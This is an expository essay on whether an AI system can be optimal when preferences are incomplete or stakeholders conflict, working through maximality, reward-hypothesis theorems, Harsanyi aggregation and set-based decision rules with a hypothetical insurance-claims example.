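# Whether AI performance can be optimal when preferences are incomplete and stakeholders conflict

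## What "optimal" means when some options cannot be ranked

In decision theory and machine learning, an option is optimal when it is at least as good as every other available option. Engineers usually apply this definition to an AI system by choosing one number, such as accuracy or profit, and training the system to maximize it. This assumes that somebody can rank all the options, but often nobody can. The system's stakeholders, the people whose interests it affects, want different things, and even one person who compares two outcomes carefully may find neither better without thinking them equally good.

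Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to handle claims. The insurer wants to pay policyholders what it owes them and also to make money, but past some point more of one means less of the other. Its engineers have four policies to choose from. Here "policy" has its machine learning meaning, a complete rule for what a system does in each situation, and "contract" means the agreement a policyholder buys. The policies differ in how readily the AI accepts valid claims and how often it disputes them or offers less than the contract promises. The figures are invented.

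| Policy | Valid claims paid in full | Yearly profit | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $10m | yes |
| B | 55% | $40m | yes |
| C | 30% | $70m | yes |
| D | 50% | $30m | yes |
| A+ | 90% | $12m | no, hypothetical |

A+ is policy A with $2m more profit. The insurer cannot adopt A+, but it is useful for testing how A and C compare. Insurance law may well forbid some of these policies, especially C, but whether a policy is lawful is separate from how it ranks.

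### Rankings with gaps

Economists and philosophers describe what a person wants with a preference relation, written x ≽ y when she considers option x at least as good as option y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this relation to define two others. She strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and she is indifferent between them (x ~ y) when both hold. When neither holds, the options are incomparable, meaning she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

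Theorists commonly require preferences to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y (written x ≽ y), and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Completeness means that for every pair of options, x ≽ y, y ≽ x, or both, so no two are incomparable. A transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked is loosely called a partial order, though mathematicians reserve that name for rankings without ties and call the more general kind a preorder. Ancestry is an example of a partial order, since a grandmother comes before her grandchildren but neither of two cousins comes before the other.

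Economists and Bayesian decision theorists routinely assume that preferences are complete, but people can often choose without complete preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing among five objects knows that she prefers the first to all the rest, so she doesn't need to rank the other four. Gaps in a ranking cause harm only when they fall among the options that might be best, as the insurer's do.

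The insurer can rank some policies without deciding how much profit a paid claim is worth. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates D because it pays 55% of valid claims in full, compared with 50% for D, and earns $40m, compared with $30m. The other five pairs remain unranked because each includes A, which pays the most claims and earns the least, or C, which earns the most and pays the fewest.

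Being unranked also differs from being equally good. A cannot be ranked against B or D, even though B is better than D. If A were exactly as good as both, transitivity would make B and D equally good.

### Optimal options and maximal options

*Maximization and the Act of Choice*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1997), distinguishes two ideas that ordinary speech conflates. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal, or undominated, if no available option is better. Sen cared about maximality, the weaker idea, because people may have to choose before they have finished judging. The insurer is in that position because claims arrive every morning, even if its board hasn't decided how A and C compare.

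Every optimal option is maximal, because if x is at least as good as every alternative, none can be strictly better than x. A maximal option is guaranteed to be optimal only if preferences are complete. Suppose nothing is strictly better than x. If every pair of options is ranked, x must be at least as good as each alternative, so x is optimal. If some pairs are unranked, this doesn't follow, because y can fail to be better than x without x being at least as good as y. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, in which case the optimal and maximal options are the same.

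A finite partial order always has at least one maximal option. To find one, a person can start with any option and keep moving to a strictly better one as long as one is available. Because the ordering is transitive, they can never return to an option they left, since it would then have to be better than itself. The list is finite, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at an option that nothing on the list beats. The insurer, starting from D, moves to B and stops there. If it starts from A or C, it does not move.

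The argument allows different starting points to lead to different options, and here they lead to A, B and C, which are all maximal. None is optimal by the dominance ranking, because an optimal option would have to be at least as good as both of the others. C earns $60m more than A, A pays three times as many claims in full as C, and B does worse than A on claims and worse than C on profit.

The proof requires both a finite list of options and transitive preferences. With infinitely many options, its conclusion can fail, as it would if every policy had an alternative that earned one more dollar and was otherwise the same. Without transitivity, it can fail even when there are only three options and every pair is ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from George Schumm, in which a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a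 blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison she finds the other colours equally attractive. For each box, then, there is another she prefers. When preferences are transitive but incomplete, there may be no optimum, but a finite list always contains an option that it would not be a mistake to choose.

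Maximality rules out D, since B is better on both figures, but it doesn't help the insurer choose among A, B and C. Researchers have faced the same problem in organ allocation. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver may travel. For each rule, they recorded outcomes including total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance organs travelled. They could discard any rule that did worse than another on every outcome, but they left the choice among the rest to the people who make transplant policy.

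### Equal, or incomparable

So far, the claim that nothing is optimal rests only on dominance, which compares options on the measures in the table without judging how much each measure matters. A person may still prefer one undominated option to another. Wang gives the deliberately extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates if cake counts for anything, but nobody finds the choice hard. A person may also find two undominated options exactly equal, as a shopper might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. A dominance calculation therefore cannot show whether anyone would, on reflection, consider A and C incomparable.

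The usual way to tell indifference from incomparability is the small-improvement test. Suppose the insurer's chief executive has studied A and C and finds neither better. Now replace A with A+, which pays the same 90% of valid claims and earns $12m instead of $10m. A+ is better than A, so if A and C were equally good, A+ would by transitivity be better than C. But she still does not find A+ better than C, which is unsurprising, since $2m is small beside a gap of $58m in profit and 60 percentage points in claims paid. A and C are therefore not equally good for her, but incomparable. The dominance ranking gives the same result, since A+ dominates A but does not dominate C.

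The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025) traces versions of the argument about preferences to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published one that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Philosophers disagree about what this test proves, particularly whether it reveals a real gap in value or only a hard judgement.

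The vocabulary varies too. Andersson and Hsieh call two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is the relation called "incomparable" above. They use "incomparable" only when no positive relation of value holds between the options, because some philosophers believe in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Indifference and incomparability can look alike from outside, since in both cases the executive might pick either option. Economists long held that choices can reveal only complete preferences. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued against this, and showed that an observer who relaxes the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition on choice, may be able to tell the two apart from behaviour. Suppose the insurer's executive regards both A and C as acceptable, and A+ then becomes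 available as well. If she was indifferent between A and C, she should now reject both, because A+ is better than A and therefore also better than C. If A and C were incomparable for her, she rejects A but still regards C as acceptable. The axiom rules out this second pattern, because it says, roughly, that if A and C were both acceptable before, C cannot stay acceptable while A drops out. An economist who insists on the axiom will therefore read her behaviour as inconsistent, when she may only be unable to rank A and C.

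The difference matters to anyone who decides for others. If a group's members are indifferent, the decision-maker can simply choose. If they are undecided, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) suggests that policy makers may do better to delay and give people information that helps them decide.

### Where the gaps come from

A ranking may have gaps because one person is torn between values or because several people disagree. The executive is torn between keeping promises to policyholders and making a profit for the firm, and cannot say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Now suppose instead that there is a disagreement, because policyholders care only about payouts and shareholders only about profit. (This is a simplification, since real policyholders also want an insurer that stays solvent.) From best to worst, policyholders rank the four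 available policies A, B, D, C, and shareholders rank them C, B, D, A. Both rankings are complete, but the two groups agree only that B is better than D. If a policy counts as better for the group only when everyone agrees, the result is the dominance ranking again, with the same five gaps.

The same mathematics describes both situations. Under the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, one utility function describes a person's preferences over lotteries (options with uncertain outcomes) if those preferences are complete and meet a few other conditions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) drops completeness, keeps the other conditions, and proves that, under a technical restriction on the possible prizes, a set of utility functions describes the preferences. In this "multi-utility representation", one option is at least as good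 as another only if every function in the set agrees. *Why Subagents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents a related result in which any consistent preferences, complete or not, match those of some committee that acts only by unanimous agreement. For the insurer, the smallest such committee has two members, one who considers only claims paid and one who considers only profit. They could represent policyholders and shareholders, or two considerations in the executive's head.

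What people can do about a gap depends largely on its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by whether they can be resolved. Some can be resolved in exactly one way, which the person only needs more information or reflection to find. Others can be resolved in several ways, and it is undetermined which one she will arrive at. The rest cannot be resolved, because she cannot weigh the options' different advantages against each other, like someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. The torn executive could be in any of these positions, and thinking longer may settle the matter in the first two. Policyholders and shareholders have already made up their minds. Unless they persuade one another, they have to settle how much each group's gains count, or who decides.

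The small-improvement test does not distinguish between the two sources. If A+ replaces A, shareholders still rank C higher, so the group still has no agreed ranking, just as the torn executive has none. One therefore has to know whose preferences leave a pair unranked before asking what a claims AI ought to do about it.

### One number and four answers

A scalar reward is a single number that scores what an AI system does. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

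A scalar reward ranks every pair of policies, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Wang concludes that using a single reward function assumes preferences are complete. Wang says that engineers who write route-planning software for self-driving cars combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one number by a weighted sum, and that nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement. An insurer that trains its AI on one number will likewise get a ranking of A, B and C, whether or not any stakeholder ranks them that way.

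There are four main answers to what "optimal" can mean for such a system. The first is that a single best policy always exists, and that two options are unranked only because nobody has yet worked out how they compare. The second is that several policies, here A, B and C, are undominated, and none of them is the single best. The third is procedural: the best policy is whichever one the stakeholders would choose, or have chosen, by a fair procedure. The fourth, held by some critics, is that optimality is the wrong standard for a system whose stakeholders have conflicting claims on it.

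## The view that a single best policy always exists

People who believe that a single best policy always exists can accept that the insurer's board doesn't know whether A or C is better. They think a fully worked-out set of goals would rank every pair of policies, and one would come first or several would tie for first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against this approach but describes it as dominant in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human values. Researchers there usually represent one person's wants by a utility or reward function, and many people's wants by an aggregate of their preferences.

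### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences over lotteries when those preferences meet four conditions, or axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The last two concern how the person treats risk.

Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is some probability p at which a person is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. This rules out any outcome so bad that she would refuse even the slightest risk of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill, at a tiny risk of being killed by a car, which many people would do even though they think they would refuse any gamble that set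 their life against $10.

Independence requires that X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z, for any third option Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however biased the coin.

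Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

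The utility function assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Continuity implies that any outcome in between is as good as some gamble between those two, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of ¾. Independence lets her replace every prize in a more complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher one.

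If the insurer's preferences satisfied the axioms, each of its four policies would have an expected utility, and the policy with the highest would be optimal. But assigning these utilities requires completeness. A traveller who cannot compare Bangkok with gambles over the other two cities cannot report a probability, such as ¾, at which she is indifferent between them. According to the encyclopedia, completeness is plausible when the options are much alike, as investment portfolios are, but it is doubtful that anyone must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers believe that rationality constrains only the judgements a person makes, and does not oblige her to make one. Expected utility theory can also be developed without completeness, as Aumann (1962) did in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, long before Dubra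 and colleagues.

Independence has critics too, though their objections weaken the idea of a single best option less. The encyclopedia gives a version of a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Offered either $2,400 for certain or a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain $2,400. Offered either a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people take the chance of $2,500. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same answer each time. No utility function fits these preferences. But someone who has them may still be able to rank every option she faces, and if she can, she has a best one.

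### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a scalar reward received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim, that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. On conflicting goals, the paper argues that one scalar can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

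Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero learned to balance territory against influence because both help to win games. The insurer, however, has no agreed score that determines the worth of a paid claim the way winning determines the worth of territory. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the general case for scalar rewards.

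Bowling and colleagues set out to establish exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, the sequences of everything a system observes and does, and over lotteries among histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and a reward follows at once. At each step, the system receives the change in utility that the step brings:

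r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step, and h·t is the history with that step added. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened. Engineers generally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories and put the same step t in front of both. The strength of the preference between them must then change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on the step alone and is the same for every pair of histories. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount γ exist such that

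u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

In words, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

An insurer could easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the board thinks that disputing a policyholder's second claim is worse than disputing her first. How bad a dispute is then depends on what else has happened, and a reward based only on the latest dispute cannot capture that. Engineers can fix this by including more information in each step, for instance by showing on every claim file how often the AI has already disputed that person's claims. Bowling and colleagues propose a similar fix for goals that penalize risk.

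Keeping more records cannot make incomplete preferences complete. Bowling and colleagues assume completeness, so their theorem gives the insurer no reason to think that its preferences are complete. Like Wang, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that make all options comparable. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

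The theorem gives critics reason to say which axiom they reject. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi balancing safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that a reward with several dimensions can express more goals than a scalar can, but the additional goals all violate at least one axiom. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is critical of the hypothesis, concedes that having many goals does not refute it. A fixed function can combine an animal's drives into one number, and if their relative importance changes with circumstances, the state that determines the reward can include those circumstances. The paper's objection concerns goals that set a minimum.

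A minimum requirement can lead the insurer to violate independence. Suppose it wants as much profit as possible while paying at least 75% of valid claims in full on average. It prefers A to C because only A meets the minimum. But a gamble with a ¾ chance of A and a ¼ chance of C also meets the minimum, since it pays 75% of claims on average, and it earns $25m compared with A's $10m. The insurer therefore prefers the gamble to A. Independence requires the opposite, because the gamble only replaces a ¼ chance of A with C, which the insurer considers worse.

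A board that puts claims strictly first, and considers profit only to break ties, violates continuity instead. It prefers A+ to A and A to C, but it would not give up a certain A for a gamble between A+ and C, however likely A+ was. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) treats such "lexicographic" priorities axiomatically. Both boards still have a best option, which is the mixture of A and C for the board with the minimum and A for the board that puts claims first. Someone can therefore stop scoring policies with a single number and still believe that one policy is best.

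### Harsanyi's theorem

The insurer also has to consider two groups of people who disagree. The economist John Harsanyi took up the general problem in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Economists at the time followed Abram Bergson in letting the formula for social welfare take whatever form a person's value judgements suggested. Harsanyi argued that the formula has to be a weighted sum.

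Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The overall ranking, which one can think of as a planner's, satisfies them too. And the planner respects unanimity: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if in addition someone finds it better, the planner finds it better. The planner's ranking then maximizes a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

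U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

with positive weights.

The proof, in outline, starts with two lotteries that policyholders value equally and shareholders also value equally. Since both groups are indifferent between them, the planner must be too. Her utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the two groups' utilities. Each group's expected utility from a coin toss between two lotteries is the average of its utilities for them. The same holds for the planner, because she also maximizes expected utility. If she values A at 80 and C at 60, she values the toss at 70. A function that always turns averages into averages is linear, so her utility must be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. Unanimity makes the weights positive, because a gain for one group that leaves the other no worse off must count as an improvement.

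To apply this to the insurer, suppose that policyholders' utility rises in step with the percentage of valid claims paid, and shareholders' with profit. (This assumes that neither group minds risk, so that shareholders would accept a coin toss between $10m and $70m in place of a certain $40m.) Let w be the weight on each percentage point of claims paid and 1−w the weight on each $1m of profit. The scores are:

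A: 90w + 10(1−w) = 10 + 80w

C: 30w + 70(1−w) = 70 − 40w

A and C both score 50 at w = 0.5. A scores higher above that weight, and C scores higher below it. They tie at 0.5 because they differ by 60 percentage points and $60m, and that weight counts each percentage point as much as $1m. The small improvement from A to A+ breaks the tie, since A+ scores 51. A planner who uses the formula therefore cannot agree with the executive, who still found A+ no better than C.

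### Weights without a complete ranking

Harsanyi assumes that the planner has complete preferences, which critics of completeness do not accept. A related geometric result assumes only that the planner avoids dominated options.

Each policy is a point on a graph, with claims paid on the horizontal axis and profit on the vertical axis. The insurer can also mix policies. If it draws lots each year, choosing A with probability ¾ and C with probability ¼, it will on average pay 75% of claims and earn $25m, a point on the straight line between A and C. With all such mixtures included, the available points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays within the set.

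The points that are better than any given undominated point on both measures lie above it and to its right, and none of them is available. These better points form a convex set, as the available points do, and a straight line can separate any two convex sets that have no point in common. Here the line runs through the undominated point. (With more than two measures it becomes a plane or hyperplane, called a supporting hyperplane because it touches the set of available points without cutting through it.) The line's slope gives a pair of weights, neither of them negative. Because no available point lies on the better side of the line, no available option scores higher than the undominated one by those weights.

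Desai, Critch and Russell prove a version of this for an AI system with two owners in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. If the system can randomize, a policy leaves no way to make both owners better off if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. An insurer that only avoids waste, without claiming a complete ranking, would therefore end up with a policy that is best under some weighting. The guarantee depends on convexity, which the four policies lack without mixtures. Among those four, B is undominated but does not come first under any weighting.

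Desai and colleagues also show that the weights may have to change over time if the owners hold different beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27, so both prefer this. In general, the system has to give more weight over time to the owner whose beliefs better predict what it observes. It still maximizes a single objective, but a fixed set of weights on the owners' utilities cannot express that objective.

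### The argument from forced choice

Even if the board refuses to set any weight because it thinks nobody can put a dollar value on a broken promise, the AI still has to handle tomorrow's claims. If the insurer runs C when it could have run A, it gives up 60 percentage points of claims paid in exchange for $60m, and so acts as though a percentage point were worth no more than $1m. Desai and colleagues make the same observation about two nations that jointly deploy a powerful AI system, and about a couple who buy a household robot. When the owners' wishes conflict, the system will compromise "implicitly or explicitly".

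If the trade-off is unavoidable, there is a good case for stating it openly, because regulators, policyholders and shareholders can read a written weight and object to it. If the engineers train the AI to imitate the company's claims staff, the trade-off remains, but nobody has decided on it and an outsider would struggle to find it.

Hidden trade-offs can also be inconsistent, which wastes money. Suppose that in motor insurance the AI gives up $3m of profit to raise the insurer's overall share of claims paid by one percentage point, while in home insurance it disputes claims when paying them would achieve the same increase for $1m. It could pay as many claims as before and earn $2m more by paying one point less in motor and one point more in home. An AI that applied the same weight to both kinds of claim would make the switch. This is the most practical argument for a single number, and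 it holds even if the board doubts that any particular number is correct.

Whether forced choice also shows that the insurer's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. Some economists equate preferences with patterns of choice. Completeness then holds automatically wherever people have to choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. If an executive cannot decide between A and C, tosses a coin and runs C, she has not judged that a percentage point is worth less than $1m, because she would have run A had the coin landed the other way.

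Most decision theorists therefore follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring something weaker than completeness. A person's preferences may have gaps, provided that she could fill them without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. The insurer meets this condition. Its dominance ranking only places B above D, and every weight between 0 and 1 keeps that order while ranking the other five pairs. But the gaps can be filled in more than one way, since a weight of 0.6 puts A first, a weight of 0.4 puts C first, and both rankings are coherent.

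### Where the weight comes from

The weight w still has to be justified. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where systems learn from several rewards at once, researchers who take a "utility-based" approach treat the weight as existing but not yet known. They assume that each user has a function that turns the measures into one number, and that engineers may have to train the system before they learn what that function is. The engineers therefore prepare a set of policies that includes a best one for every weight the user might have. Desai and colleagues cite a method by Roijers and colleagues (2015) that approximates such a set. For the insurer's four policies, the set contains only A and C, so the board does not need an exact w and only has to decide whether a percentage point of claims is worth more or less than $1m.

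This is sensible if the board has a weight to uncover. But policyholders who care only about claims would set w at 1, and shareholders who care only about profit would set it at 0.

Harsanyi's theorem does not settle the matter either. Greaves writes the planner's formula as an unweighted sum, which is possible because each person's utility function has no natural unit. Doubling the unit used to measure policyholders' utility has the same effect as halving their weight, so someone has to decide how the groups' units compare before the sum can rank A against C. Harsanyi thought that how far the weights rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information is available about the people concerned.

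Equal weights are no more neutral than any others. A and C tie at w = 0.5 only because the scores measure claims in percentage points and profit in millions of dollars. If the engineers had measured profit in units of $10m, A would have overtaken C at w = 1/11 and scored 45.5 to C's 18.5 at w = 0.5. An engineer who weights both measures equally, hoping to favour neither group, therefore values a percentage point of claims at either $1m or $10m, depending on the units.

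## The view that there is a set of undominated policies but no single best

A board that cannot justify an exact weight may still be able to justify a range. Suppose the insurer's directors agree that paying one more percentage point of valid claims is worth at least $0.67m of profit and at most $1.5m. That puts w between 0.4 and 0.6, and they see no reason to favour one weight in that range over another. On the view that rational choice needs only a maximal option, they should reject any policy that another beats at every weight in the range, and they can rationally adopt any of the remaining policies.

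Sen defended this view with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between two haystacks. If the ass cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal. But either is better than starving, so the ass has good reason to eat from one of them, even without a reason to prefer it to the other. An insurer that kept running D until its board had ranked A, B and C would make the same mistake, since B pays more claims and earns more than D.

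### Utility without completeness

Aumann's 1962 theory keeps a single utility function u. If a person prefers x to y, then u(x) is greater than u(y), but a higher utility does not always mean that she has a preference. For a board with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the score at w = 0.5 is such a function. It ranks B above D, as the board does, but also A above B, where the board has no preference. Maximizing such a function always leads to a maximal option, because any option preferred to it would have a higher utility. The insurer could therefore train its AI on w = 0.5 and get an acceptable policy, but the scores would not show which rankings the board endorses.

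The multi-utility representation that Dubra and colleagues proved keeps this information. For two lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U

Here x runs over the possible outcomes, p(x) is the chance of x under lottery p, and U is a set of utility functions. Each sum is an expected utility. If p has the higher expected utility under some functions in U and q has the higher under others, the person does not rank the two. When U contains only one function, the formula reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

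The insurer's U has one function for each weight w in the range. Each policy's score changes at a constant rate as w rises, so a policy that scores higher than another at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere in between. The board therefore only has to check the ends.

| Policy | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 50 | 58 | 74 |
| B | 46 | 47.5 | 49 | 52 |
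| C | 54 | 50 | 46 | 38 |
| D | 38 | 40 | 42 | 46 |

When w is between 0.4 and 0.6, all three other policies beat D, whereas only B ranked above it by dominance. A, B and C remain unranked against one another. The range also fits the executive's answers in the small-improvement test. The hypothetical A+ scores 43.2 at one end of the range and 58.8 at the other, so it beats A at both ends but scores below C at w = 0.4.

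Directors may also disagree about facts, such as how many customers will leave if the AI disputes their claims. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995) allows for this by using a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. One option is better than another if it has the higher expected utility under every pair. Keeping the pairs together excludes combinations of beliefs and values that no director holds. Suppose one director expects many customers to leave and cares mostly about profit, while another expects few to leave and cares mostly about claims. Both may support paying more claims. A director who expected few to leave and cared mostly about profit might oppose it, but nobody on the board holds that combination.

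### Maximality and E-admissibility

Two common rules determine which policies are acceptable, given a set of admissible weights. Under maximality, a policy is acceptable if no single alternative scores higher at every admissible weight. Under E-admissibility, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, a policy is acceptable only if, at some admissible weight, it scores at least as high as every alternative. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) defines versions of both rules for AI systems that learn from people's choices.

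B is maximal but not E-admissible. It beats A at weights below about 0.46 and C at weights above about 0.55, so neither A nor C beats it across the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. But it never beats both at the same weight, so it is never the best of the three. A and C meet both criteria.

The case against B is that either A or C does better at every value the board accepts for a percentage point of claims. But the board does not know which one, and replacing B with either could make the result worse. B scores at most 9 points below the best policy, while A and C can each fall 12 points short, so a board that wants to limit its largest possible shortfall has a reason to choose B.

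If the insurer can choose between A and C by a yearly coin toss, both rules reject B, because the toss would lead it to pay on average 60% of valid claims, five percentage points more than under B, and earn the same $40m. In general, the rules agree if every mixture of policies is available and the set of weights has no gaps. But a regulator might well refuse to let an insurer decide by coin toss how to treat its customers, and B would then be acceptable under maximality again.

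E-admissibility also depends on exactly which weights are included. The coin toss scores 48 at w = 0.4, 50 at 0.5 and 52 at 0.6, and it ties for best only at 0.5. If the board regards every weight in the range as reasonable, the toss is E-admissible. If the range only summarizes the views of two directors, one at 0.4 and one at 0.6, the toss is not E-admissible, although both directors rank it above B. Maximality gives the same answer in both cases because the unanimous comparisons between pairs of policies are the same. To apply E-admissibility, the board must know whether anyone holds the weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

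The choice between these rules does not matter if the board's range lies to one side of the tie between A and C. Suppose the directors think a percentage point is worth between $1.5m and $4m, so that w lies between 0.6 and 0.8. A then scores highest at every weight in that range, so it is optimal in the full sense. The board's preferences are still incomplete, since C beats D at 0.6 and D beats C at 0.8, but the board does not need to rank two policies it will not use.

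### Planning with partly ranked outcomes

The insurer's board has only four policies to compare, and it knows the average results of each. A planning system has to build its policies from many actions whose results are uncertain, and its user may have ranked only some of the outcomes. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) developed a method for this in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* and tested it in a simulated garden, where a robot bee pollinates flowers on a limited battery. The owner, Bob, most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then some other flower. The worst outcome for him is pollinating only daisies, only orchids or nothing. In between are two outcomes he cannot compare: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flower but starting with daisies or orchids. Rain or a passing bird may interrupt the robot, so a policy can only make each outcome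 more or less likely.

To turn Bob's ranking of outcomes into a ranking of policies, Rahmani and colleagues select several sets of outcomes. One policy is better than another if it is at least as likely to end in each of the sets, and more likely to end in at least one. They borrow three ways of selecting the sets, called stochastic orders, from mathematics:

| Stochastic order | Sets of outcomes that a policy should make likely |
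|---|---|
| Weak | the best; the best or tulips only; the best or two kinds |
| Weak* | the best or tulips only; the best or two kinds; anything but the worst |
| Strong | all four of the sets above |

These orders can rank the same policies in opposite ways. Suppose a risky policy has an even chance of the best and the worst outcomes, and a safe policy has an even chance of the two in the middle. Each has a 50% chance of ending in "the best or tulips only" and a 50% chance of ending in "the best or two kinds". The weak order ranks the risky policy higher because only that policy can reach the best outcome. The weak* order ranks the safe one higher because it never leads to the worst. The strong order leaves them unranked. Bob's preferences among outcomes do not determine which policy he should want, so an engineer who picks the weak or the weak* order is choosing an attitude to risk for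 him. The strong order avoids this because it ranks one policy above another only if every utility function that fits Bob's ranking does too, but it leaves more policies unranked.

The planner then combines a model of the garden with a record of which flowers the robot has pollinated so far, and in what order. It treats the probability of finishing in each set of outcomes as a separate objective. Rahmani and colleagues prove that any Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated under the chosen stochastic order, so engineers can use existing multi-objective software. Such software often maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives, and the case study examines how different weights affect the result. The weights only select one undominated policy from many, and nobody has to claim that they measure what Bob values. Computing all the undominated policies is generally infeasible,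 so a planner finds some of them or approximates the set.

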